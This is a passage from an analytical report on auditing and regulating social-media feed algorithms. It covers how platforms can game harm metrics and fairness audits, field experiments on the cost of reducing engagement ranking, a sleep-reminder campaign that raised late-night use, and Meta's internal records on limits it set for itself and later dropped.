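With the original scores, the same reasoning has to use 0.10, the lowest score of any harmful variant. The ceiling is then 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0, which is useless because a share cannot exceed 1.

Under the repaired metric, the platform does best by giving 7.4% of its recommendations to harmful class 1 and the rest to the harmless item. Its payoff drops from 0.82 to 0.67, so it has a strong reason to lobby for the original metric.

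Averaging the scores within each class would also stop the swapping, but the ceiling would be 0.421 and the platform would choose a harmful share of 14.6%. Burnat and Davidson prove that taking the maximum score in each class is the mildest repair that treats equivalent variants alike and never scores a variant below the detector's original score. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, this repair cut the average harmful share from 100% to 11.6%. However, they built the catalogues so that every harmful class contained a low-scoring variant that the platform preferred, so the result doesn't show how large the reduction would be on a real service.

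### What the ceiling depends on

The detector has to recognise at least one variant in every harmful class. If it scores every variant in a class at 0.05 or less, the ceiling rises to at least 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. Burnat and Davidson would then report that class as uncertified and exclude it from the calculation, which is honest but leaves the platform free to use that class.

The auditor's judgements of what is harmful also have to be accurate for each variant, not just on average, because the platform can send all its traffic to the few variants that the auditor has misjudged. If the chance of error is at most 18% for each variant and α is 0.90, the ceiling on expected harm is 0.20 / 0.90 + 0.18, or about 0.40.

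Burnat and Davidson's model leaves out several other problems, including bargaining over the protocol, new variants from outside the published list, and sampling error. Bargaining may be the most serious, because the classes depend on how sure the auditor must be that two variants mean the same thing. In a smaller example, raising that threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 splits one harmful pair and cuts α from 0.85 to 0.10, which returns the ceiling to 2.0 at a budget of 0.20. A company that persuaded a regulator that its altered version was "different content" could therefore undo the guarantee without changing the feed.

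The model also takes for granted that the auditor sees what real users see.

### Answering the auditor differently

Carmakers have sold vehicles whose software recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during the test. A platform that can identify an auditor could similarly comply more closely with the rules while being audited.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but gives each of them another reason, such as their white shoes. They prove that a single explanation is never enough to detect the lie, because the service can always construct an innocent rule that would have produced the same decision and explain that rule instead. Facebook's notes telling users why they are seeing an advert have this weakness.

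If a bouncer turns away one visitor for wearing white shoes but admits another who is also wearing them, the two visitors can show that his stated reason was false. A tester can check an automated service by looking for similar pairs of profiles. Le Merrer and Trédan trained a neural network on 1,000 German credit records and calculated how many pairs a tester would need to try to be 99% confident that it was not discriminating. The tester would need 160 pairs when changing four sensitive characteristics at once, but 2,555 when changing only sex and marital status. A service can block anyone who sends that many requests.

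The method works even less well for feeds because it relies on answers that exclude each other. A club either admits someone or doesn't, but a platform can recommend one post without ruling out another. Two users who get different posts for the same stated reason therefore haven't found a contradiction.

In later work, the auditor has some prior knowledge of which answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that changes its answers only for the auditor. The audit tests whether two groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. If the platform knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always choose some that look both plausible and fair, so a public test dataset gives no protection against a dishonest platform.

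A private set of cases with known correct answers works better, because a platform that alters answers to look fair will get some of those cases wrong. Even so, the platforms in the experiments could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. With more test cases, the gap they could hide shrank to zero on an easy task, recognising smiles in photographs. On the other tasks, they could still hide part of the gap even with 5,000 cases. Models make more mistakes on hard tasks even when their answers haven't been altered, which makes the errors caused by altering answers harder to detect.

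A feed has no correct order for an auditor to check it against. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists comparison with an independent trusted source among the known defences against manipulation, and feeds that real users agree to share could serve as that source. The paper also notes that existing defences assume the auditor is honest.

Another defence is to hide the audit's questions from the platform. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta ran Japanese regulators' searches for scam adverts so it could delete the results before the regulators saw them. They show that a platform may need to change very few answers. In an audit of 400 cases split equally between two groups, each altered answer moves the measured gap by 1/200, so a platform whose gap is 0.01 too wide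 has to alter only two.

Suppose the auditor already knows the true answers to five of the 400 cases, and each of these has an 80% chance of going unrecognised. The chance of catching the platform is

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵ ≈ 0.02

Under the new protocol, the platform must first answer, say, 2,000 cases and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them using a cryptographic method that hides its selection from the platform. The platform must therefore make its answers look fair across all 2,000, with a margin in case the sample looks less fair than the whole. Under Godinot and colleagues' formula, altering about 220 answers is enough to give the platform a 95% chance of passing the fairness test. The auditor's chance of detecting the manipulation rises to about 37%. In experiments on three real datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection.

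The improvement depends on how much the platform fears failing. Altering about 10 answers would bring the gap across all 2,000 cases down to the limit. The auditor would be no more likely to catch the manipulation than before, since 10 in 2,000 is the same proportion as 2 in 400. The protocol would still help, because with the gap at the limit the platform would fail the audit about half the time.

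To use this protocol, a regulator needs the legal power to demand answers but no access to the model itself. The regulator should also choose the cases, or at least agree to them. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that when the company supplies the sample, minimal changes to the data can make a system that breaks a fairness rule appear compliant.

### Changing the system afterwards

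A platform can also answer every question truthfully and then replace the system. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They assume the platform must keep giving the same answers to the cases the auditor tried, since the auditor could repeat them, but may change its answers to any others. If the platform's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing test cases beats picking them at random, because the answer to one case carries no information about the others. They conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send queries.

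Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room the company keeps. The gap between two groups can grow after the audit by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of cases whose answers the company would want to flip, B the number the auditor can check and s the size of the larger group. Take two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, with half of each approved. To make the gap as wide as possible, the company would approve the 500 rejected applicants in one group and reject the 500 approved ones in the other, so N is 1,000.

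| Cases the auditor checks (B) | Gap the company can still open |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 |
| 600 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

To leave the company no room to adapt, the auditor would have to check half of all applicants, and it would have to be the right half. This is a worst case because it assumes that the company can build a model that gives any pattern of answers. When Verma and colleagues used ordinary models, the company could do less damage, and a larger audit reduced that damage but did not eliminate it.

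Feeds are harder to audit than loan models in one respect. A feed changes every hour for legitimate reasons, so an auditor who repeats a test and sees different posts has learned little, whereas a different answer from a loan model would show that the model had changed. Repeated testing can still detect a change in the overall mix of posts, but Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, describe the methods behind current Digital Services Act audits as point-in-time checks designed for fairly static systems.

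### Comparing feeds under different inputs

Some rules concern how a platform treats different users, and an auditor can test these without deciding which posts are harmful. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, consider any rule of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two inputs". One of their examples is that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on whether a user leans left or right.

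The auditor invents two users who differ only in their politics, runs the algorithm for both and estimates from each feed the distribution that its posts came from. It flags the platform if the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. In the simplest case, each post has one score for its attitude to vaccines, and only the average can differ between the feeds. With m posts per feed, a known standard deviation σ and a 5% rate of false alarms, the auditor flags the platform if

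(difference in averages)² / σ² ≥ (2 / m) × 3.84

For 50 posts and σ = 1, the difference has to reach 0.39 for the platform to fail. If the posts within each feed vary more, with σ = 2, it has to reach 0.78. A platform can therefore pass by making each feed more varied. Cen and Shah count this as a benefit, since left-leaning and right-leaning users would both see a wider range of views. But the added variety also lets the platform keep a larger average difference between the two groups' feeds.

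The auditor needs to run the algorithm on inputs of its choice, including invented browsing histories, and see the resulting feeds. It doesn't need the code or any real user's data, and it can repeat the test after every update. If the platform passes, the test approximately guarantees that even a user who believed everything in the feed would make decisions that are statistically hard to tell apart under the two inputs being compared.

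The proof requires that feeds be very long and that posts be drawn independently of one another. Real feeds don't meet the second condition, because platforms deliberately space out posts from the same source. The proof also requires the platform to treat the auditor like everyone else, so the test is open to all the evasions described above.

### Why a harm score does not reveal the objective

None of these tests identifies what the platform is maximising. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the platform maximises engagement throughout. The repaired metric restricts which mixes are allowed, and the platform chooses the most engaging of those. Their ceiling is robust because it holds for any objective, but for the same reason a pass is compatible with every objective.

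The harmful share depends on the available items as well as the objective. If the harmless item in the table were worth 0.85 to the platform instead of 0.66, a platform maximising engagement would show nothing else, and its harmful share would be zero. A platform could also pass the test after drifting back to engagement ranking. If 3% of its recommendations were harmful when it ranked by survey answers, a full return to engagement ranking would raise that share to 7.4%, which is still low enough to pass.

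A ceiling on harmful exposure comes close to serving the purpose of the EU's systemic-risk duty, at least for harms that come from individual posts. But it would be nearly worthless for enforcing China's ban on models that lead users into addiction, because a feed of harmless videos has a harmful share of zero even if it keeps someone awake until three in the morning.

Cen and Shah's test also can't show what a platform is optimising for. They leave the platform's objective open (it could be time spent on the platform) and prove that under some conditions the platform can pass without doing worse on that objective. A regulator could try to aim the test at engagement by comparing feeds for two hypothetical users who differ only in how long they watched past videos. This would show whether watch history affects the feed. But a model can learn to predict watch time from other inputs, such as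 the accounts a user follows, so the platform could pass and still maximise watch time. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) instead compares a platform's feed with a reference feed. If the reference were chronological, a difference would show that ranking had an effect, but not what the ranking was for.

To check the objective, an auditor has to see how the company built and chose its system. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) sets out what auditors can detect with different levels of access. An audit of the training data and code can reveal that a company edited its model's parameters by hand, which queries alone cannot.

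Selection is harder to catch because a company can train many models by a legitimate method and keep the one it likes best. An auditor who reruns the code on the same data will get the same model and find nothing wrong. A ranking team does this when it tests twenty compliant formulas and launches whichever brings the most impressions. *Adversarial Multiplicity* suggests combining code and data audits with pre-registration, in which the company records its plans before it starts.

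That proposal assumes that companies will describe their methods vaguely but won't invent records, because the penalties for outright lying may be severe. The assumption may not hold under the Digital Services Act, which sets a low cap on fines for withholding information.

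## Field experiments: what weaker engagement ranking costs a platform

The hypothetical platform that weighed a fine against drift stood to gain 3% of its turnover a year by drifting. Field experiments give some evidence on the real figure. Researchers randomly assign users of a live platform to different feeds and compare how much each group uses it. Most of these experiments measure time spent or survey answers, which are only a rough guide to profit. Their results range from a large loss to a small gain from weaker engagement ranking.

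### Replacing the feed or removing part of it

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to a reverse-chronological one for about three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), Luo, Yao and Zhang report that drastic changes like this, which for them include deactivating Facebook entirely, reduce usage and engagement by roughly 20 to 50%.

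A loss anywhere in that range would explain why no very large platform makes a chronological feed its default in the EU. The benefits were also mixed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds.

Lighter changes reduce time on the platform much less. A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Iyer reports that the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more. Removing reshares therefore reduced time spent by about 5% (1.64/1.73 ≈ 0.95).

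Another experiment in the same project, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut what users saw from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third for three months. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues report in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that this had no effect on time spent. They cite it as evidence that moving away from an engagement-optimised feed doesn't automatically reduce engagement; the effect depends on which posts are removed.

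### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested the effect of hiding toxic posts, which critics of engagement ranking particularly object to. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded normal use for two weeks, then hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a random half of the participants. It hid anything that a language classifier estimated at least three in ten human raters would call toxic, which was 6.6% of what the platforms would otherwise have shown. The hiding lasted six weeks, and the participants didn't know its purpose.

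| Platform | Change in active time per day | Change in adverts seen per day |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −1.3 minutes (9%) | −2.3 (27%) |
| Twitter | No detectable change | −0.5 (6%) |
| YouTube | −0.6 minutes (7%) | Not measured |

On Facebook, the percentage drop in adverts seen was three times the drop in time spent. Adverts appear between posts, and these users also went through about 23% fewer posts and comments, even counting the hidden ones. Measuring only time spent may therefore understate what a platform loses.

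The researchers price Facebook adverts in the United States in 2022 at $6.72 per thousand views. At that price, showing a user 2.3 fewer adverts a day loses the platform about 1.5 cents a day, or $5.60 a year. For a hundred million users, the loss would be over half a billion dollars a year. This calculation assumes that everyone behaves like these volunteers, who were unusually heavy desktop users, and that advertisers wouldn't pay more per view if views became scarcer. The advert count for Facebook is also approximate, because a language model picked out the adverts from the text of posts, and in a small check it missed about one in ten.

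Even so, a 27% fall in adverts is far larger than the 3% in the invented example. If a real rule cut a company's revenue by 9%, a third of that fall, the company would lose more each year than the largest fine the Digital Services Act allows. A rule with a higher threshold for toxicity would cost less, but the experiment tested only one threshold.

Users may have engaged with the toxic posts without liking them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. The researchers also found some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but no such evidence for posts that were merely profane. The hateful posts are a plausible example of the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues model, in which an item holds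 a user's attention but makes the visit worse.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a reverse-chronological one and also considered a feed built on users' stated preferences. It found that the political tweets Twitter recommended left users angry or sad. But it compared the timelines at a single point in time, so it could not show whether a feed based on stated preferences would keep or lose users.

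### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been on the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest on the chronological one, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

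Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 82% of those switched to the algorithmic feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Among people who had been on the algorithmic feed, 79% of those switched to the chronological feed said this, compared with 80.5% of those who stayed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The data are too imprecise to show whether a platform gains more by turning engagement ranking on than it loses by turning it off. On the researchers' combined index of engagement, switching it on raised use by 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.25. Switching it off lowered use by 0.06, with an interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01, so the likely sizes of the two effects overlap heavily. The index also relies on users' reports of their own habits, and about 15% said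 they hadn't kept to their assigned feed most of the time.

The evidence on what people saw and whom they followed is stronger. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activist accounts. Gauthier and colleagues found that these users' chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than that of users who had never switched. Users who left the algorithmic feed did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

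A chronological feed can therefore preserve some effects of earlier engagement ranking, because it shows posts from accounts that the ranking led people to follow. This weakens the EU right to a non-profiled feed for anyone who has spent years on the default. The feed would fully comply with Article 38 but still show them many of the same accounts.

Nobody in the experiment went from chronological to algorithmic and back, so the persistence is inferred by comparing two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more often. Reweighting the data to account for such differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control.

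### A ranking that raised use on one platform

The longest of these experiments is also the most encouraging for regulators. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Before users saw their feeds, a browser extension changed the first few dozen posts the platform had selected. Two of the rankings moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

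Averaged over the five rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. For scale, participants in the toxic-content experiment spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook and 24 on Twitter on their desktops. The rankings also narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

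Engagement fell on two of the three platforms, as Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible*, although the paper's full title promises less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Stafford quotes Stray as saying that the team doesn't know why X was different, and guesses that X had pushed its ranking so far towards infuriating posts that users found the alternatives a relief. If so, X could have gained users' time and public goodwill from a milder ranking, and a rule requiring one would have been easy to enforce. But the ranking that favoured posts of interest to both parties significantly reduced time on X, so the gain depends on which alternative X uses.

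The extension worked on posts that the platforms had already chosen, largely for engagement, and some of the rankings only changed their order. The small losses therefore came from adjusting the output of engagement ranking. A rule that made a company replace the ranking objective itself could cause much larger losses.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read and that these rankings may have displaced posts people valued. This would matter to a company worried about retention, because people can keep spending time on a feed for six months while gradually coming to like it less.

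### Does the cost fade?

The published experiments offer little direct evidence that better retention eventually makes up for an early loss of engagement. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. Their experiment ran longer than that, so they suspect they measured lasting effects. If so, the losses on Facebook and Reddit would continue, and so would the gain on X. But a single average for the whole period can't show whether a loss was shrinking or growing at the end.

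People who have worked inside platforms are more optimistic. After a workshop with platform staff, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that signals other than engagement have "much unrealized potential" and can improve outcomes for both platforms and society. The obstacles they describe are mostly technical and shared by many platforms.

Their view is a judgement about potential, but it suggests that a company may stick with engagement partly because better signals are expensive to develop. If so, a rule forcing every platform to invest in them could cost less in the long run than a six-week experiment would indicate.

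### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Another, worse reason the cost of a restraint can disappear is that the recommender system learns to get around it. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time for bed. It wanted to reduce unhealthy late-night use and to be seen doing so.

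From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive a boost for these clips. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software calculated each video's score for these users as

score = usual prediction + b (for a sleep reminder the user has not yet seen)

The platform set b, a small bonus, at a fixed value it has not disclosed. The bonus stopped for a user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so each user received at most one boosted clip, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. The rest of the ranking stayed the same.

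Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall. Only 18% of the boosted group had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, people who saw one because of the boost nearly doubled their late-night use.

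The increase outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign showed no change, as one would expect if the boost caused the increase. Time spent on live streams, which the boost didn't apply to, didn't change either.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to gaps in what the system had learned about users before the campaign. A recommender system rarely shows a user the kinds of video it predicts they will dislike, so it collects little data that could correct a wrong prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video needs a score of 0.30 to enter the feed. The system gives celebrity videos 0.20 for a certain user, although an accurate prediction would be 0.50, so it never shows one and the error persists. The campaign then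 adds 0.15 to the score of a reminder video featuring a celebrity, which enters the feed with 0.35. The user likes the celebrity and watches to the end, and the system raises its prediction for celebrity videos to 0.32. That is above the 0.30 threshold, so the next celebrity video enters the feed even after the bonus ends.

The system could not use the clip's advice. It recorded that someone had watched a clip of a celebrity at two in the morning, and it searched for more videos that such a person would watch.

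The make-up of the feeds supports this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the boosted group's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of anime videos was 2.5% higher. The share of videos about books was 2.4% lower, and that of current affairs videos 1.3% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign.

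Luo and colleagues think that better matching by the system is a likelier cause than the main alternative, which is that the clips worked as advertising and made people more interested in celebrities. Users became more likely to watch what the system offered them across almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrity content.

The researchers' evidence is indirect because they observed the feeds, not the system's internal predictions. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than gaming, which fits poorly with a theory about undiscovered interest in celebrities. The theory also implies larger effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences the researchers found are too small to rule out chance. People may also watch different things at night, so the late nights could explain some of the change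 in the feeds. The randomised comparison still establishes that the campaign raised use, whatever the mechanism.

This platform ranked by engagement before, during and after the campaign, so it didn't abandon a better system for engagement ranking. But the same process could undo a restraint imposed by law. If a regulator required a bonus for sleep reminders and left the rest of the formula to predict watch time, responses to the reminders would become training data for that prediction. The rule's effect could then reverse without any engineer deciding on it, even while the rule stayed in force and the company complied. An inspector would still find the bonus in the code and the reminders in the feed.

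The company could keep responses to the reminders out of the training data, but it would have little commercial reason to do so. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover what users want and aren't getting, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of protecting users. A platform could therefore run a well-being campaign sincerely and also profit from it.

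### When a rule binds the whole market

These experiments changed the feeds of a limited number of people while everything around them stayed the same. A rule would also change what rivals, creators and the software do, so the cost to a platform could be higher or lower than in the experiments.

A platform that weakens engagement ranking can lose users' time to its rivals. Iyer reports that the users moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. In the toxic-content experiment, people spent roughly two minutes a day less on the three treated platforms and 1.8 minutes more on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing. Some of that time might have stayed on the treated platforms if the same rule had covered the other sites. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much time a platform would lose under a rule that covers every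 competitor, but they are a fair guide for a company that fears it will be the only one to comply.

Creators also respond to ranking, so Milli and colleagues warn that a comparison at one moment misses how an algorithm changes what people post. Stray and colleagues expect creators to make more constructive posts if the major platforms reward them, which would strengthen the social benefit. But creators might also learn to make posts that look constructive and are just as gripping as the old ones. Platforms would then recover the lost engagement, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether the rule had worked or creators had got round it.

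Browser extensions also keep the platform's software from adapting to the change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked this by comparing the posts that the platforms selected for each group before the extension hid any, and found almost identical levels of toxicity. A company obeying a law would retrain its models on the new feed, as the Chinese platform apparently did, and the models would optimise for whatever engagement the rule still allowed.

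Researchers need the company's consent to observe its software from inside. Meta helped to shape the questions and methods of the 2020 studies. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Critics later disputed the chronological-feed results because Facebook had emergency changes to its ranking in place during part of the study.

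Experiments run without a platform's consent also have limits. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely largely on what users told them, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without their knowing. Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey.

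Companies' own holdouts avoid most of these problems. They can include phones and often run for six months or more. A regulator could require them, but for now outsiders mostly learn the results when a company publishes them, a court orders their release or an employee leaks them.

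## Company documents: what happened to limits that platforms set themselves

Platforms limited their own ranking systems before any law required it, and leaks and lawsuits have since revealed what happened to some of those limits. A company can drop a voluntary limit without risking a fine, so these cases test how far its own interests lead it to keep one.

Most of the public record concerns Meta, whose papers came out through leaks in 2021 and a series of trials in 2026. The selection is skewed, because lawyers choose exhibits that hurt the other side and employees who leak papers have often lost an argument inside the company. At a federal trial in Oakland in August 2026, four US states and Meta cited the same internal survey. The states stressed that one teenager in five felt worse after using the apps, while Meta stressed that 41% felt positive, according to The Next Web's *‘The young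 ones are the best ones’*. Such papers are good evidence of dates, formulas and decisions but weaker evidence of motives, and nobody can use them to work out what share of voluntary limits fail.

### Facebook swaps one kind of engagement for another

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family over passive viewing. He presented the change as a sacrifice, telling users to expect time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported a second motive from internal documents: comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

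The company measured success with a point system. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A significant comment earned the same basic points whether it was friendly or hostile.

Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. In tests that August, the change also slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Facebook did limit passive viewing, but it had replaced one measure of engagement with another, as YouTube had done in 2012.

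Problems appeared within months. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. Facebook's data scientists found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Parties and publishers had an incentive to blame the algorithm for their own choices, but the company's researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

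Part of Facebook's ranking formula raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to share it or comment on it. Facebook weakened this part for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed a wider change. According to her memo of April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the meaningful-interactions measure, which Facebook had introduced two years earlier to restrain passive viewing and was now protecting from further limits.

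Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people exploit any optimisation to some extent and that the company had a team to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone was answering a broader charge than Facebook's researchers had made. They had said that the new ranking changed what parties and publishers chose to post.

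### Emergency changes that came and went

Around the US election of November 2020, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow viral posts and reduce the reach of inflammatory or misleading ones. Meta gave a full list to the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but the list is not public. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, discusses the twelve that appear in a leaked committee memo, which Jackson helped to write. They include these five:

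| Change | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Demote posts in proportion to the estimated chance that they were hate speech or incitement | Ended in early December, restored after 6 January |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | Ended on 30 November, restored after 6 January, ended again in late January |
| Demote posts from users who repeatedly shared false claims | Ended in December, restored briefly in January |
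| Demote videos from news publishers with low quality scores | Still in place when Meta supplied its list |
| Leave groups less than 21 days old out of recommendations | No known end |

Temporary measures are supposed to end, so removing them broke no promise. Facebook said in 2021 that it had adjusted them as the warning signs it was monitoring changed, and that some had stayed. But it restored several within about six weeks of dropping them, which suggests it later judged that it had dropped them too soon. Facebook removed at least some of the measures because they slowed growth. It ended certain changes to groups after an internal study found that they reduced group growth a lot relative to the harm they prevented.

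The emergency changes also affected a scientific result, because the chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and its control group used the emergency version of Facebook's feed for part of that time. The published study did not report the changes. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period beginning on election day.

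The experiment found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and affected the control group from 3 November, or 51 of the study's 91 days, the difference without them would have been about 32%. Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than chronological order, but the gap would have been narrower than the study reported.

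This correction is rough, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop. Jackson reports that the researchers who ran the experiment stand by their process and results, and point out that they had warned the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggests. Their paper also said that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Readers couldn't apply this caveat properly, because they didn't know that the ranking had changed during the study.

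A regulator that relied on a company's holdouts would have the same problem. Changes to the ordinary feed can make a new version look better or worse even if nobody intends to mislead. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register significant changes to their algorithms, and that the public still doesn't know the dates and exact effects of most of the 63. A dated log of changes would have let outsiders see the problem at once.

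### Political posts: four years down, then back

In early 2021, Facebook began testing showing users less political content. That August, responding to user surveys and criticism after the Capitol attack, it announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The change resembled the one that Zuckerberg had declined to make broadly 16 months earlier.

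Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. It said that the reduction had followed users' wishes but had been blunt, and that it would bring political content back, again using signals such as likes and views to predict which political posts each person wanted. Zuckerberg said that users were now asking for this content. The announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, so political pressure is another plausible explanation.

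The limit lasted about four years, longer than most of the emergency measures. Meta cited user feedback both when it introduced the limit and when it ended it. Users' wishes may well have changed, but outsiders had no continuous series of survey results to check this against. A company can end a voluntary limit based on private surveys whenever it interprets those surveys differently.

### Time spent: from goal to milestone

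In 2024 Zuckerberg told Congress that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising time spent on its apps. In 2026, at a trial in Los Angeles over whether Instagram and YouTube had addicted a child, the plaintiff's lawyer confronted him with emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he wrote about raising time spent by double-digit percentages, according to Cyprus Mail's *Zuckerberg says Meta no longer designs apps to maximize screentime* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) gives the goal for 2016 as a 12% increase. At the Oakland trial, the states produced a 2016 email that named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall company goal.

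Zuckerberg replied that Meta once had such goals and then dropped them. In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026, he said Meta moved to other metrics some time in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). The old emails are consistent with that account, since they show Meta's goals in 2016 but not in 2024.

Later documents are harder to reconcile with it. They contained "milestones" for average daily use of Instagram that rose 15%, from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Zuckerberg testified that time spent is a proxy for whether people find Instagram valuable, and that expecting use to rise is different from asking a team to increase it.

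The distinction between a forecast and a goal is fair. Large companies forecast their sales, and a forecast changes people's behaviour only if rewards or decisions depend on it. If use stalls at 42 minutes and nothing follows, the milestone was a forecast. But it works as a goal, whatever managers call it, if they reject a change because it would keep use below the milestone.

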